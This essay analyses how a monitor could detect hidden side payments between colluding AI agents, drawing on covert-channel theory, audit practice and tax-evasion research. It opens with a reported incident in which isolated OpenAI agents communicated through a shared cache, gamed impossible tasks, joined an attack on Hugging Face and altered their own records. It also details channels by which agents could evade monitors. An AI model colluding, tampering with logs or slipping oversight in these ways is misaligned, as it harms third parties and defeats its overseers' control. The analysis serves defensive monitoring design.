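The experiment followed a much larger case. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software, using many agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared package cache, a store they fetched software from. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two employees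 of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they wanted to find a way to pass anyway. A method that worked for one would probably work for others, and passing it on took little effort. The agents therefore had a common aim, and most shared what they found without asking for anything in return.

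Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. If an experiment ended an agent's run, the agent could not collect a reward afterwards, so a promise of later payment probably doesn't explain its choice. It might have been returning help it had already received. One agent, deciding whether to keep a promise to run an experiment, cited both fairness and the value of the results to others.

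The sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. The agents organising the experiments looked for volunteers with little of their budget left, and several volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances. Another agent abandoned an experiment because it judged that the likely benefit did not justify the risk to its own task.

METR found a few explicit trades. In one, an agent asked another to help keep a shared file available and offered the same help in return. Such trades were a very small share of the activity, and METR did not notice agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

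METR also used AI to classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Each agent could have several motives. The AI tagged 97 as wanting information about the program that would score them, and 21 as wanting to help their peers, strengthen the group or return help. The second category combines generosity with reciprocity, so it doesn't show how many agents were repaying a favour. METR did not check the classifications in detail, and some agents had altered parts of their own records.

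Training may explain some of the cooperation. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that agents in earlier training runs left notes in shared infrastructure, often as reminders to themselves or to test a system. Other agents found the notes and sometimes concluded that they could use the same place to collaborate. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, where working together helped. OpenAI illustrates the behaviour with an invented message that gives the answer to one question and asks for the answer to another. This resembles an offer to trade, but the sender has already given its answer and cannot withhold it if nobody replies.

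Shared purpose therefore explains most of the behavior METR describes. Habits learned in training explain some of the rest, and exchange explains only a little. The agents all worked for OpenAI on similar tasks, and many ran on the same model. A and B, however, have different principals and compete for the same contract, so the incident is only weak evidence that B would give up the contract for A's sake.

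## What would a complete record have to contain?

A record is complete if it includes every transfer large enough to buy a favour. How large that is depends on what B gives up by doing the favour. If the platform pays B 9 for a genuine bid, a transfer worth 5 to B cannot buy the bid's withdrawal, so the monitor can ignore it. If the platform pays nothing for genuine bids, B loses nothing by withdrawing, so even a transfer worth 1 might be enough. The monitor can therefore manage with a less detailed record when the platform rewards honest bidding.

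The limit applies to the total value B receives for one favour, regardless of how much A spent. A monitor that discards records of small payments therefore still has to keep their sum.

To catch every off-ledger transfer, the record has to cover every party that can receive value and every resource that can be used to transfer it. It also has to include a price or baseline for judging each transfer. It must run long enough to include late payments, and the agents must be unable to alter it.

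| Requirement | Through the principals | Through outside markets | Through a shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every party that can receive value | Principals, their owners and sister companies | Holders of wallets and trading accounts, and anyone whose bill A could pay | Every agent that can use what A changed |
| Every resource that can carry it | Purchases, wages, shares | Futures, goods, tokens, computing credit | Files, software, reservations, places in a queue |
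| A price or baseline | What an honest buyer would have paid | The market price at the time | What B could have earned without the change |
| A long enough period | Until any year-end settlement | Until both sides have closed the trade | Until B has used the result |
| Records the agents cannot alter | Bank records | The exchange's or provider's records | A log outside the agents' reach |

A record that fails on one row can miss the payment even if it satisfies the others. Suppose the monitor has a year of unalterable bank records for both principals and knows what every purchase was worth. If A's principal overpays a company that belongs to the brother of B's owner, the monitor sees only an overpayment to an apparently unrelated company. Related-party rules would fill part of that gap. In a shared environment, the price is usually the hardest part to establish, because a favor such as clearing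 a queue has no invoice and its value to B depends on the baseline.

### Which resources can carry value?

Computer security has a systematic way to list possible channels, the shared resource matrix, which Richard Kemmerer published in 1983. It is a table for finding covert channels, which are routes that two programs can use to pass information even though nobody built them for communication. Butler Lampson described the problem in 1973.

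Each row of Kemmerer's matrix is a property of a shared resource, such as whether a file is locked, and each column is an operation that programs can perform. An R marks an operation that reads the property, and an M marks one that modifies it. If one program can modify a property and another can read it, the analyst has found a possible channel. The analyst then checks whether the first program can cause the change on purpose, whether the second can detect it, and whether the two can coordinate their timing.

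To search for payments, the matrix's columns become the parties, and a U for "can use" replaces the R because B has to benefit from A's change, not just notice it. The matrix below assumes that A may spend its principal's money and that B does not manage its principal's accounts.

| Resource | A | A's principal | B | B's principal | Who could record a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's balance on the platform | M | – | U | U | The platform |
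| Bank account of B's principal | M | M | – | U | The banks |
| Futures account of B's principal | – | M | – | U | The exchange and the brokers |
| B's credit with a cloud provider | M | M | U | U | The cloud provider |
| Shared folder of results | M | – | U | – | Whoever hosts the folder |
| Places in a shared job queue | M | – | U | – | Whoever runs the machine |
| A's bids in later auctions | M | M | U | U | The platform |
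| A's private notes | M | U | – | – | Nobody needs to |

Every row except the last has an M on A's side and a U on B's, so each of those rows is a possible channel. The platform's payment ledger covers only the first row, and its bid log covers A's later bids. Five different organisations or groups hold the records for the other five channels.

The matrix does not show how much each channel can carry, so the monitor has to estimate it. If B's reward for bidding is 9 and nothing in the shared folder could be worth more than 2 to B, the monitor can leave the folder out, provided B cannot collect the other 7 elsewhere.

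Kemmerer's method also traces indirect routes. If an operation reads one property and changes another, anyone who can read the second may learn about the first. Payments can also pass through third parties, as when A overpays a packaging supplier by 15 and the supplier then gives B's principal a discount of 15. To find this route, the monitor must add a column for the supplier, which can use A's overpayment and can change what B's principal pays. That is manageable on a closed platform with a few dozen members, but a large company may have thousands of suppliers, each with suppliers of its own.

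### How long must the record run?

Sumo wrestling shows how a payment can arrive months after the favour. Each wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament. The eighth win moves him up about 11 places in the rankings, while any other win moves him up about 3. A wrestler who enters the last bout with seven wins therefore has much more to gain than an opponent who already has eight.

Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, examined about 32,000 sumo bouts between 1989 and 2000. On the last day of a tournament, wrestlers who needed one more win got it about 25 percentage points more often than expected. Extra effort could explain those wins, but the opponent also won unusually often the next time the same two wrestlers met, and results were back to normal by the meeting after that. Duggan and Levitt concluded that wrestlers lost the return bout in exchange for at least some of these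 wins.

The pattern also appeared in later data. According to the sports history site Playing Pasts, Dietl, Lang and Werner (2010) found that the earlier winner was 10% less likely than predicted to win the next meeting in the late 1990s, and 13% less likely between 2003 and 2006.

Sumo has six tournaments a year, so a record of only one would contain the favour but not the repayment, and even a complete record of the wrestlers' bank accounts would contain neither. The monitor on the auction platform should also keep records across encounters, retaining the bid log at least until A and B have met again.

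### A gate for every transfer

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Many would write their own programs, and a hostile user could exploit a flaw in the operating system to reach secret files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a component called a reference monitor. Every time a program tries to use data, another program or a device, the monitor checks whether the program's user is allowed to do so.

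Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism. It must always be invoked, so that no program, including the operating system, can bypass it. It must be tamper-proof, because nobody can trust a check that a user can alter. And it must be small enough to analyse and test. Operating systems of the time met none of these conditions well. They had more than 100,000 instructions, too many to check for errors, and often ran with memory protection suspended.

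A payment gate could follow the same design. A would have no direct access to money and would have to ask the gate to pay. The gate would record the payer, the recipient, the amount and the time before releasing the money.

Such a record is complete only if every transfer passes through the gate, and this is the hardest condition to meet. A gate on A's wallet would record an overpriced packaging purchase or a cloud credit for B, but it would miss a payment that A's principal makes from its own bank account. A repair to shared software involves no payment, so recording it would require a separate gate on the file server.

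The size condition is a reason for the gate to record payments without judging whether they are fair. A simple program can record that A paid 35 for data, and a separate program should read the record afterwards and estimate what the data was worth. If the gate used a language model to price each purchase, nobody could test the gate exhaustively, and A might learn to describe a bribe so that it looked like a fair price.

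The designer also has to decide what happens when the gate cannot write to its record. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) covers this problem for the software layer that allows or blocks an agent's use of tools. Several published designs write their records later or let the action go ahead when logging fails. A fail-closed design blocks the action instead, which keeps the record complete but also stops legitimate payments whenever the log is down. If the gate records a payment and then crashes before sending it, the record contains an entry for a payment that never happened, while paying first can leave a payment with no entry.

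### What agents' own logs leave out

Agents already keep logs, but these are poor evidence against the agents themselves. Most agents log to a simple text file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

A common remedy is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so editing an old entry breaks the links that follow. But the chain can't protect entries that were never made. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines hash chains with blockchain storage to protect the events it records, but it explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal and does not guarantee that every event reaches the system. A chain can also lose its newest entries without detection. *No Decision Without a Record* notes that the chain still passes verification in this case, because the remaining links are intact.

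*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent whose signed log lists three outgoing emails while the company's mail gateway shows four. It also proves that no method of reading the agent's log can detect such an omission. Applied to the auction, the proof compares two possible histories, one in which A pays B nothing and one in which A pays B 15 and leaves the payment out of its log. The log is the same in both, so any rule that uses only the log and clears A in the first history would wrongly clear it in the second.

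Proving a payment is therefore easier than ruling one out. One verified transfer refutes the claim that A paid B nothing. To support the claim, the monitor needs an independent record that would have shown a payment if A had made one. Zhao and colleagues recommend that a second system, such as a gateway that another team runs, also record each important type of action. They also recommend regularly comparing the two records in both directions.

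Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in *Hearsay* (Dai and colleagues, 2026) that compared the log an agent's software kept about itself with a log kept outside the software. The researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the software's own log. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while the outside log flagged all 28. An outside log still misses whatever bypasses it, and Zhao and colleagues assume in their proofs that its writer is accurate and independent.

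### Looking for entries that nobody made

Auditors have a routine for this problem. *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard on sampling for auditors of companies listed in the United States, explains that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. Even checking every recorded entry would not reveal the missing ones.

The auditor has to start from a source that would include the missing items and trace them into the books. To find unrecorded sales, an auditor can take a sample of shipping documents and look for the matching sales in the books. To find unrecorded debts, the auditor can check whether bills the company paid after the end of the year were listed as owing in that year's accounts. Tracing from the books to the documents only lets the auditor check whether the recorded sales really happened.

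A good place to start looking for side payments is a resource that B must have used. Suppose a cloud provider's meter shows that B ran 400 hours of computing in March, but B's principal received invoices for only 300. Either somebody else paid for the other 100 hours or the provider gave them away, and the provider's billing records should show which. Checking the entries on the auction platform would not have revealed the discrepancy.

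The same approach works for a shared folder, where the monitor can start from the files that B opened and trace each one to the agent that wrote it. For payments between principals, the monitor can start from deliveries of data and look for the matching contracts in the bidders' declarations. An overpriced but properly declared sale would pass this test, because the record would lack only the true value of the data.

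### Comparing two parties' records

A trade usually leaves a record on each side, and a mismatch can reveal what one side left out. *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2004) compares Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product. Importers paid tax on what they declared to Chinese customs, so they had a reason to declare less.

Fisman and Wei measured the gap as log(exports) − log(imports) for 1,663 products in 1998. The gap grew by about 3% with each extra percentage point of tax. Much of the evasion was mislabelling, in which importers declared a highly taxed product as a similar one with a lower tax. In furniture, for example, the gap in 1996 was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed products in each narrow category than for the least taxed. China made its furniture taxes uniform in 1997, and the difference fell to about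 3%.

The gaps themselves were misleading because Chinese customs apparently counted some goods that Hong Kong shipped from other places as Hong Kong's own. China therefore tended to record more imports than Hong Kong recorded exports, which made the average gap across products negative. Fisman and Wei could still detect evasion because there was no reason for this error to rise with the tax rate. A monitor could likewise check whether mismatches between bidders' records grow when the stake is large or after B withdraws.

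The method has limits that matter more for side payments than for customs. It revealed a pattern across products but did not identify the importers who had cheated. It also depended on Hong Kong's figures, which Fisman and Wei took as the true value of the trade. A and B both want to hide the side payment, so agreement between their accounts proves little. The monitor should compare their accounts with those of a bank, an exchange or a cloud provider.

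A middleman can also make the comparison unreliable. Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2005), in *Offshoring Tariff Evasion*, found that traders sent a larger share of goods through Hong Kong when Chinese tariffs were higher, although the detour gave them no legal tax advantage. They attribute this to some trading hubs making evasion easier. If A pays B through a third firm, A's accounts list that firm as the recipient and B's list it as the payer, so neither shows a transfer between A and B.

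### Do the totals add up?

A monitor can also look for a missing payment without knowing how it travelled, by checking whether a party became richer than its recorded dealings can explain. For any period:

change in wealth = expected earnings + net recorded transfers + residual

Net recorded transfers are a party's receipts from others on the ledger, minus its payments to them. The residual is whatever the other terms don't explain. Wealth has to include the principal's accounts, because a payment may arrive there. The monitor must also add back anything the party received and used up, such as computing time.

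Suppose A wins the auction at 100 and sends B 15 through a channel that the monitor cannot see.

| | Change in wealth | Expected earnings | Net recorded transfers | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 40 | 0 | −15 |
| B | 15 | 0 | 0 | +15 |

The two residuals cancel out because the payment loses nothing on the way. If *k* were 0.6, B's residual would be only +9.

Earnings are never perfectly predictable, so one residual of 15 proves little. The numbers in the rest of this calculation are an illustration and do not come from any study. Suppose the errors in the monitor's forecasts are independent, average out to zero and have a standard deviation of 20. If A sends 15 after each of *n* auctions, B's residuals add up to about 15*n*, while the random error in that sum has a standard deviation of 20√*n*. The ratio is:

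15*n* / (20√*n*) = 0.75√*n*

The total reaches 3 after 16 transfers. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an honest agent would reach a total that high by chance about once in 740 tests.

Subtracting A's residual from B's gives a faster test. Each transfer widens the difference by 30, but the standard deviation of the error rises only to 20√2, or about 28.3. The ratio is then about 1.06√*n*, which reaches 3 after 8 transfers. Even then, the monitor has only an even chance of catching the pair, because random error is as likely to leave the total below the threshold as above it. For a 90% chance, the monitor would need 33 transfers when looking at B alone and 17 when comparing B with A.

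The result depends heavily on the assumption that A's and B's errors are independent. If both depend on the same market, their errors tend to move together and partly cancel out in the difference. If one tends to gain what the other loses, as rivals may, their errors move in opposite directions.

| Test | Transfers needed to reach three standard errors |
|---|---|
| B's residual alone | 16 |
| Difference, independent errors | 8 |
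| Difference, errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 4 |
| Difference, errors with a correlation of −0.5 | 12 |
| Difference, independent errors, A loses nothing | 32 |

The forecasts must also be right on average. If the monitor underestimates an honest agent's earnings by 3 in every auction, the residuals will reach three standard errors after 400 auctions even without a side payment, and a longer record will make this false result more statistically significant. The monitor can remove a constant error by comparing auctions in which B withdrew with those in which it bid, but it would then need 32 of each to reach three standard errors.

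Another solution is to compare B with similar parties that probably take no side payments, as economists have done to estimate bribery. Gorodnichenko and Peter (2007), in *Public Sector Pay and Corruption*, found that public employees in Ukraine earned 24–32% less than private ones but spent about as much, and attributed the difference to bribes. Sarullo, Gorodnichenko and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Corruption from Household Income and Consumption Micro-Data*, extended the approach to 57 countries. They stress that it needs a comparison group without corruption and that innocent differences can distort it. For example, public employees may save less because their jobs are safer. If most bidders on the auction platform take side payments, B's residual will look normal.

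### What a residual can prove

Tax prosecutors in the United States have used a similar calculation, called the net worth method, since at least the case against Al Capone in 1931. In *Holland v. United States* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a couple whose net worth had grown by about $32,000 in 1948, a year in which they reported $10,211 of taxable income. The couple said the money came from more than $100,000 in cash savings. To rebut this, the prosecution pointed out that they had earlier lost their furniture over an unpaid balance of $92.20.

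The court nevertheless called the method "so fraught with danger for the innocent" that judges must examine its use closely. It required prosecutors to establish the taxpayer's starting wealth with reasonable certainty and to show a likely source of taxable income. If they relied on the calculation alone, they also had to investigate any explanation the taxpayer gave that they could reasonably check. A monitor needs similar safeguards, because B may have found a new customer or sold an old asset. Even an unexplained gain does not show that the money came from A or that B withdrew in return for it.

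Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. A platform with 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, so a monitor that tests each pair in one direction and flags every difference above three standard errors should expect about 7 false alarms even when nobody is colluding. With 1,000 agents, it should expect about 670. Raising the threshold to 4.3 standard errors would keep the chance of any false alarm among the 100 agents below about 5%, but would increase the number of transfers needed from 8 to 17. The monitor could instead test only pairs in which one agent has repeatedly withdrawn in the other's favour, which would reduce the number of tests and link each residual to a possible favour.

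The check works best for money, because what leaves one account normally arrives in another and both amounts are in the same unit. It works fairly well for computing time, which providers meter and sell at known prices, but the monitor still has to find out whether B needed the hours.

Payments made in information are harder to detect. If A gives B a copy of a customer list, A's residual is zero, as in the last row of the table above. Subtracting it only adds noise, so the monitor does better to look at B alone. The monitor also has to estimate what the list was worth to B, and B may not earn anything from it for months.

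A favour that A still owes B does not appear in B's wealth. When A repays it by withdrawing from a later auction, B earns 40 from a contract that the platform recorded. If the monitor bases its forecast of B's earnings on the outcome of that auction, the forecast is also 40 and the residual is zero.

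## Can a complete record be achieved?

Recording every transfer requires knowing every route that value can take. Computer scientists have had the same trouble with information for more than fifty years. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. The customer can use wrong answers as evidence to demand a refund, but a leak, like a hidden payment, generally leaves no such evidence.

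Lampson divided the possible leaks into three kinds, each of which has a counterpart in payments.

| Kind of channel | How a program could leak data | How A could pay B |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Writing a file that its owner can read | Leaving a finished computation in a shared folder |
| Legitimate | The bill, which the owner has to see | Buying something at an inflated price |
| Covert | Its effect on how busy the computer is | Keeping a shared machine free when B needs it |

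### Lampson's rules

The simplest rule is total isolation, which bars a program from calling any other program. Lampson rejected it as "quite impractical" because even a request to the operating system counts as a call. An agent that could not buy, sell or touch anything others use could not pay B, but it also could not supply the service it was bidding for.

A weaker rule, transitivity, lets the program call another program if the customer trusts that program or confines it too. For payments, the rule lets A buy packaging if the monitor trusts the supplier not to pass value on to B or records the supplier's dealings as well. The same condition then applies to the supplier's own suppliers. The rule is practical only if the chain soon reaches parties that the monitor can trust.

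Under Lampson's masking rule, the customer determines everything that the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. Customers therefore write their own bills, and Lampson pointed out that purchase orders work this way. The vendor publishes its rates, the customer works out the price, and the vendor can refuse the job. A platform could similarly let A buy data only at a published price. If that price matched the data's value, A could not pay 35 for data worth 20.

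The lysine producers, however, paid each other through purchases at the ordinary price. To mask such a payment, someone other than A would have to decide what to buy, how much and from whom, and those decisions are a large part of A's job.

To enforce masking, the operating system holds the program to what the customer specified, even if this means slowing it down or adding pointless disk activity. The host of a shared machine could likewise give every agent fixed time slots, so that A could not help B by leaving the queue, but the machine would then sit idle whenever an agent did not need its slot.

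Lampson's customer also has an advantage over the monitor, because the customer runs the program and wants to confine it, while A's principal may want the payment to go through.

All these rules require a list of the channels. Lampson thought their number "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite". He doubted, without proving it impossible, that anyone could rigorously identify them all in even a moderately complex system. Kemmerer's matrix later made the search more orderly, but analysts can enter only the resources they have thought of. The list also changes. A monitor that finished its list in April 2025 would have left out x402, which Coinbase introduced the following month.

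Enforcement can take a lot of resources, so Lampson suggested a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how much a channel can carry. For example, restricting the form of the bill could reduce what it reveals to between a few bits and a few tens of bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

### How much harm can one bit do?

In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that limiting a leak may not limit the harm when the two sides are strategic, meaning each can reason about what the other will do.

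Suppose a program handles a bank customer's file and can leak one bit of it. An ordinary program has no reason to choose a damaging bit. But two strategic agents may both realise that the fact worth knowing is whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, so one needs to send the other only a yes or no. That one bit may do much of the harm of leaking the whole file.

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on how much information can leak supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three further conditions holds: the sender is not strategic, the two sides have too little in common to settle on the same damaging fact, or the channel carries less information than that fact contains.

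That last condition can be very demanding. If a yes-or-no fact is true with probability *p*, the information it contains is

*H* = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*) bits.

This is 1 bit when yes and no are equally likely. For a diagnosis that one person in a hundred has, it is only about 0.08 bits, so the channel would have to carry less than a tenth of a bit in total. If the harm is spread over thousands of bits, as in a long customer list, an ordinary limit of a few dozen bits is enough. Schroeder de Witt accepts that Lampson's approach still works in such cases.

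The note is a theoretical argument and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how often real agents would settle on the same fact without discussing it. In the auction, though, A needs only one bit to tell B to withdraw, and the withdrawal costs the buyer 30. Limiting how much the agents can say to each other is therefore unlikely to stop them from arranging the withdrawal.

### Is value easier to limit than information?

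A payment has to compensate B for what it gives up, so a monitor can leave small channels unrecorded if it knows the most that each can deliver to B. Call these amounts *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and so on. B stays honest if

*L* ≥ *u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub> + …

Suppose B can receive at most 2 through the shared folder, 3 through the job queue, and 3 through purchases too small to record. The total is 8, so a reward of 9 is enough even if the monitor never checks any of these channels. Lampson's doubt still applies, because a channel missing from the list has no limit.

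The cap has to be small compared with what B loses by doing the favour, not just compared with the harm. Suppose an inspection agent loses only 1 by ignoring a fault that will cause somebody else to lose 1,000. A payment of 2 is then enough to make ignoring the fault worthwhile for the agent. Payments resemble Schroeder de Witt's leaks in this respect, and a cap prevents only favours that would cause the agent a substantial loss.

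Small transfers can also add up. Suppose 1 unrecorded unit can reach B after each auction. That is too little to buy a withdrawal every time, but enough to buy one after nine auctions. In general, if *u* can reach B per auction, A can pay B to withdraw from at most a fraction *u*/*L* of auctions in the long run. Here the pair could rig one auction in nine, which would cost the buyer an average of 3.3 per auction instead of 30. The cap makes collusion rarer but doesn't end it, and to apply it the monitor also has to know which accounts belong to B's principal.

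Promises are harder to cap because A's promise to repay B next year moves no value today. Lampson started by requiring that a confined program keep no memory between calls. An agent without memory cannot keep track of a debt, and wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in Cahyono's experiment. But many users want an agent that remembers them, and principals would still remember the debts. The cap therefore has to apply when A repays, and by then B's principal may have left the platform.

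A short message can also let its recipient collect a large benefit that is already available. Suppose B's principal has to stock one of two products. One will earn 40 and the other 10, but B's principal doesn't know which, so either choice is worth 25 on average. A's principal knows, and sharing the answer takes one bit and raises the expected profit of B's principal to 40. The extra 15 comes from the customers of B's principal, so nothing leaves A's accounts. If B's principal were stocking ten times as much, the same bit would be worth 150.

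Neither a limit on messages nor a cap on transfers would reliably stop this kind of payment. It requires A to know something that B's principal needs, and B's principal to believe it. The risk is therefore greatest between firms in the same trade, which are also the most likely to bid against each other.

Schroeder de Witt adds that greater capability helps the agents more than their overseers, because capable agents can make their messages hard to interpret. This worry is weaker for ordinary payments, because a bank can record a transfer without understanding the agents' messages about it.

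### What happens when records cover only some income?

Tax authorities have long worked with incomplete records. Employers and banks report many of the payments they make to people, but nobody reports the rest. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns to estimate how much income people misreport. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the estimates for tax years 2014 to 2016.

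| How much others report to the IRS | Share of income misreported | Tax lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial reporting, and the payer withholds tax | 1% | $7 billion |
| Substantial reporting | 6% | $15 billion |
| Some reporting | 15% | $43 billion |
| Little or no reporting | 55% | $126 billion |

These figures are old but still in use. The IRS (2024) based its projections for 2022 largely on the same audits. Johnson reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that an update planned for autumn 2025 is late.

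The rate is lowest for income where the payer withholds the tax before the taxpayer receives the money. A payment gate works on the same principle, since it acts before the money moves. But the table does not show how much of the difference is due to the records themselves, because a plumber's accounts are also more complicated than an employee's payslip, and the IRS counts honest mistakes as well as evasion.

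The IRS also estimates what its own examiners miss by adjusting their results to match what the best examiner would have found. This raises its estimate of the yearly tax lost through individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion. GAO notes that the estimate could still be too low if every examiner misses certain kinds of evasion. A monitor that estimates missing payments from the ones it has caught would have the same problem with payments made through an unknown channel.

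A Danish study, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), found a similar pattern. It used a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, and tax officials thoroughly audited a random half. Evasion was close to zero for income that third parties reported and substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. An earlier working paper with the same title gave rates of 0.3% and 37%, and found that third parties reported 95% of all income. On those figures, the remaining 5% of income accounted for more than four-fifths of the evasion.

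The Danish measurements are representative because the audits were random, but the two kinds of income are still not alike. Auditors may also miss more when they have no outside record to compare with, which would make the true difference larger than measured.

A ledger that covers 95% of transfers between agents may stop fewer than 95% of side payments, because A and B both want to hide the payment, and A can choose how to pay B and will prefer a transfer the ledger does not cover. Wages are different, since most employees cannot choose how their employer pays them and employers have little reason to hide wages.

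### Where activity goes when a channel closes

Taxpayers often misreport when they can choose which figures to misreport. In 2011 and 2012 Ecuador's tax authority compared companies' reported revenue with information from their customers, card companies, customs and banks, and sent almost 8,000 notices to firms that had reported too little. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) found that only 11% to 19% of the firms filed a corrected return, depending on the tax year. Some notices never arrived, but firms also risked little by ignoring them, because the authority could prosecute a firm for failing to respond only if it had delivered the notice by hand, and it had used e-mail.

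Firms that raised their reported revenue also raised their reported costs, by an average of 96 cents for each extra dollar. When the notice stated the authority's figure, they added 93 cents of revenue per dollar of discrepancy, so their taxable profit rose by about 3.7 cents (0.93 × 0.04). Employees were entitled to 15% of profits and the state took 25% of the rest, so the state gained about 0.8 cents of tax per dollar of discrepancy.

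Firms most often adjusted "Other Administrative Costs", which the authority could not check without a full audit. Some of the added costs may have been real, because firms sometimes leave out genuine costs to look smaller. But Carrillo and colleagues doubt that firms were simply correcting mistakes, because more than a quarter of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue, and the offsets were similar whether the discrepancy was small or large.

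The first round of notices told firms about a discrepancy but not its size. Firms that raised their declared revenue added only 36 cents per dollar of the discrepancy, and few matched the authority's figure. A monitor that asks a bidder to correct its declaration must also choose how much to reveal. If it reveals which payments it knows about, the bidder can admit to exactly those. If it reveals nothing, the bidder will probably admit to less, but the monitor can catch it if the new declaration still omits a payment on record.

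Ecuador's firms could change only their paperwork because the notices concerned earlier years, but owners of offshore wealth changed what they bought. Under the Common Reporting Standard, governments automatically exchange information about financial assets held abroad, but not about real estate. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022), in *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?*, studied purchases of British property by foreign companies. After the standard took effect, purchases by companies from the tax havens most exposed to it rose significantly. The rise shows that some money moved into real estate, but not what share of hidden wealth moved.

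Closing a channel can still help even if payments move to another one. A building is slower and more expensive to buy and sell than a bond, so an owner who moves wealth from bonds into property loses some of the ease of trading. For side payments, the benefit of closing a channel depends on how efficient the next one is. The table uses invented efficiencies and the usual stake of 30, and assumes each channel is large enough to carry the whole payment.

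| Best channel still open | *k* | Reward that keeps B honest | Reduction from the latest closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside exchange | 0.9 | 27 | – |
| Overpriced data | 0.85 | 25.5 | 1.5 |
| Computing credit | 0.7 | 21 | 4.5 |
| Repairs to shared software | 0.3 | 9 | 12 |

Closing the exchange alone achieves very little because agents can use data sales instead, which work nearly as well. Most of the benefit comes only when the last channel is closed. A monitor that tries one measure and sees little effect may wrongly conclude that recording does not work. Carrillo and colleagues reach a similar view of tax in poorer countries. They think third-party reports alone will probably raise little revenue there, but could become useful as coverage widens and checks on other entries improve.

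### What would fuller recording cost?

Suppose recording each of the first three channels costs the platform 5 per auction. Recording all three costs 15 and lowers the necessary reward by 18, so it is worth doing. Recording only the exchange and data sales costs 10 and lowers the reward by only 6. A platform that cannot afford to record all three may do better to spend the money on a larger reward for honest bids.

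The platform's budget leaves out what reporting costs others. In Ecuador, companies that want to deduct their purchases from their sales tax must list every supplier and the amount they bought from each. If similar paperwork cost A and B 6 each per subcontract, they would give up the honest subcontract that saves 10, because the paperwork would cost them 12 in total. Nobody would record the loss, because the subcontract would never exist. Small bidders would be hit hardest, since large firms can spread the cost over many deals. Driving small bidders out would reduce the competition that the record is meant to protect.

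Wider coverage also means less privacy. Under the transitivity rule, the monitor has to follow value through suppliers and sister companies that never joined the platform. The people who run those businesses gain nothing from the auction, but the monitor records their prices and customers. It then becomes the kind of program that worried Lampson, one that collects and keeps other people's data, so somebody has to confine it too.

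One way to limit this is to leave the records where they are and ask narrow questions. A bank could tell the platform only whether A's principal had paid B's principal more than 9 that quarter. This is far less intrusive than handing over the accounts, but Schroeder de Witt's argument still applies, since a single yes could reveal that two firms are preparing a merger. The answer would also miss a payment made through a third firm, and each further question to catch one would reveal more.

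The case against complete enforcement is familiar from tax. *New IRS Tax Gap Estimate*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that closing the tax gap entirely would be very costly and that excessive enforcement can undermine civil liberties. The right amount of recording depends on the stakes. A regulator might reasonably demand bank records from firms bidding to build a hospital, but few people would accept the same scrutiny for agents haggling over second-hand furniture.

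### Which systems could have a complete record?

A sealed simulation comes closest to a complete record. Its operator runs every agent and the whole environment, so it can save each change as it happens, and it can wipe the agents' memories between runs to cancel any debts. If the agents care only about their scores, an outside payment cannot help them. The operator can also rerun an episode without an act to estimate what that act was worth to B. The weak point is the seal. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate although the company had meant to isolate them, and some altered parts of their own records. The operator therefore needs to keep the record outside the simulation and test the seal separately.

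A company whose agents deal only with one another can get fairly close to a complete record of transfers of money and computing time. It owns the accounts, can route all spending through a checkpoint, and can read its own server logs without anyone's permission. It can also remove many motives for side payments by judging the agents on their joint results. Shared files are harder to account for, because the company can log every change but not know what each was worth to another agent. Once the agents buy from outsiders, the company sees its own side of each purchase but not what the seller does with the money. It may also have little desire to investigate if collusion between agents harms its customers and raises its profits.

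A platform whose agents serve many principals can have a complete ledger of what happens on the platform, but not of what the principals do elsewhere. It can ask for declarations and bank records, which will make the channels they cover much less attractive for side payments. The tax evidence suggests that the remaining side payments will concentrate wherever nobody reports. This gap may be tolerable when stakes are small, because arranging a secret payment takes time and trust. Two principals are unlikely to go to that trouble for 30 cents in a single auction, but they might if their agents meet a thousand times a day. For large contracts, the platform has to assume that the principals can pay each other without its knowledge.

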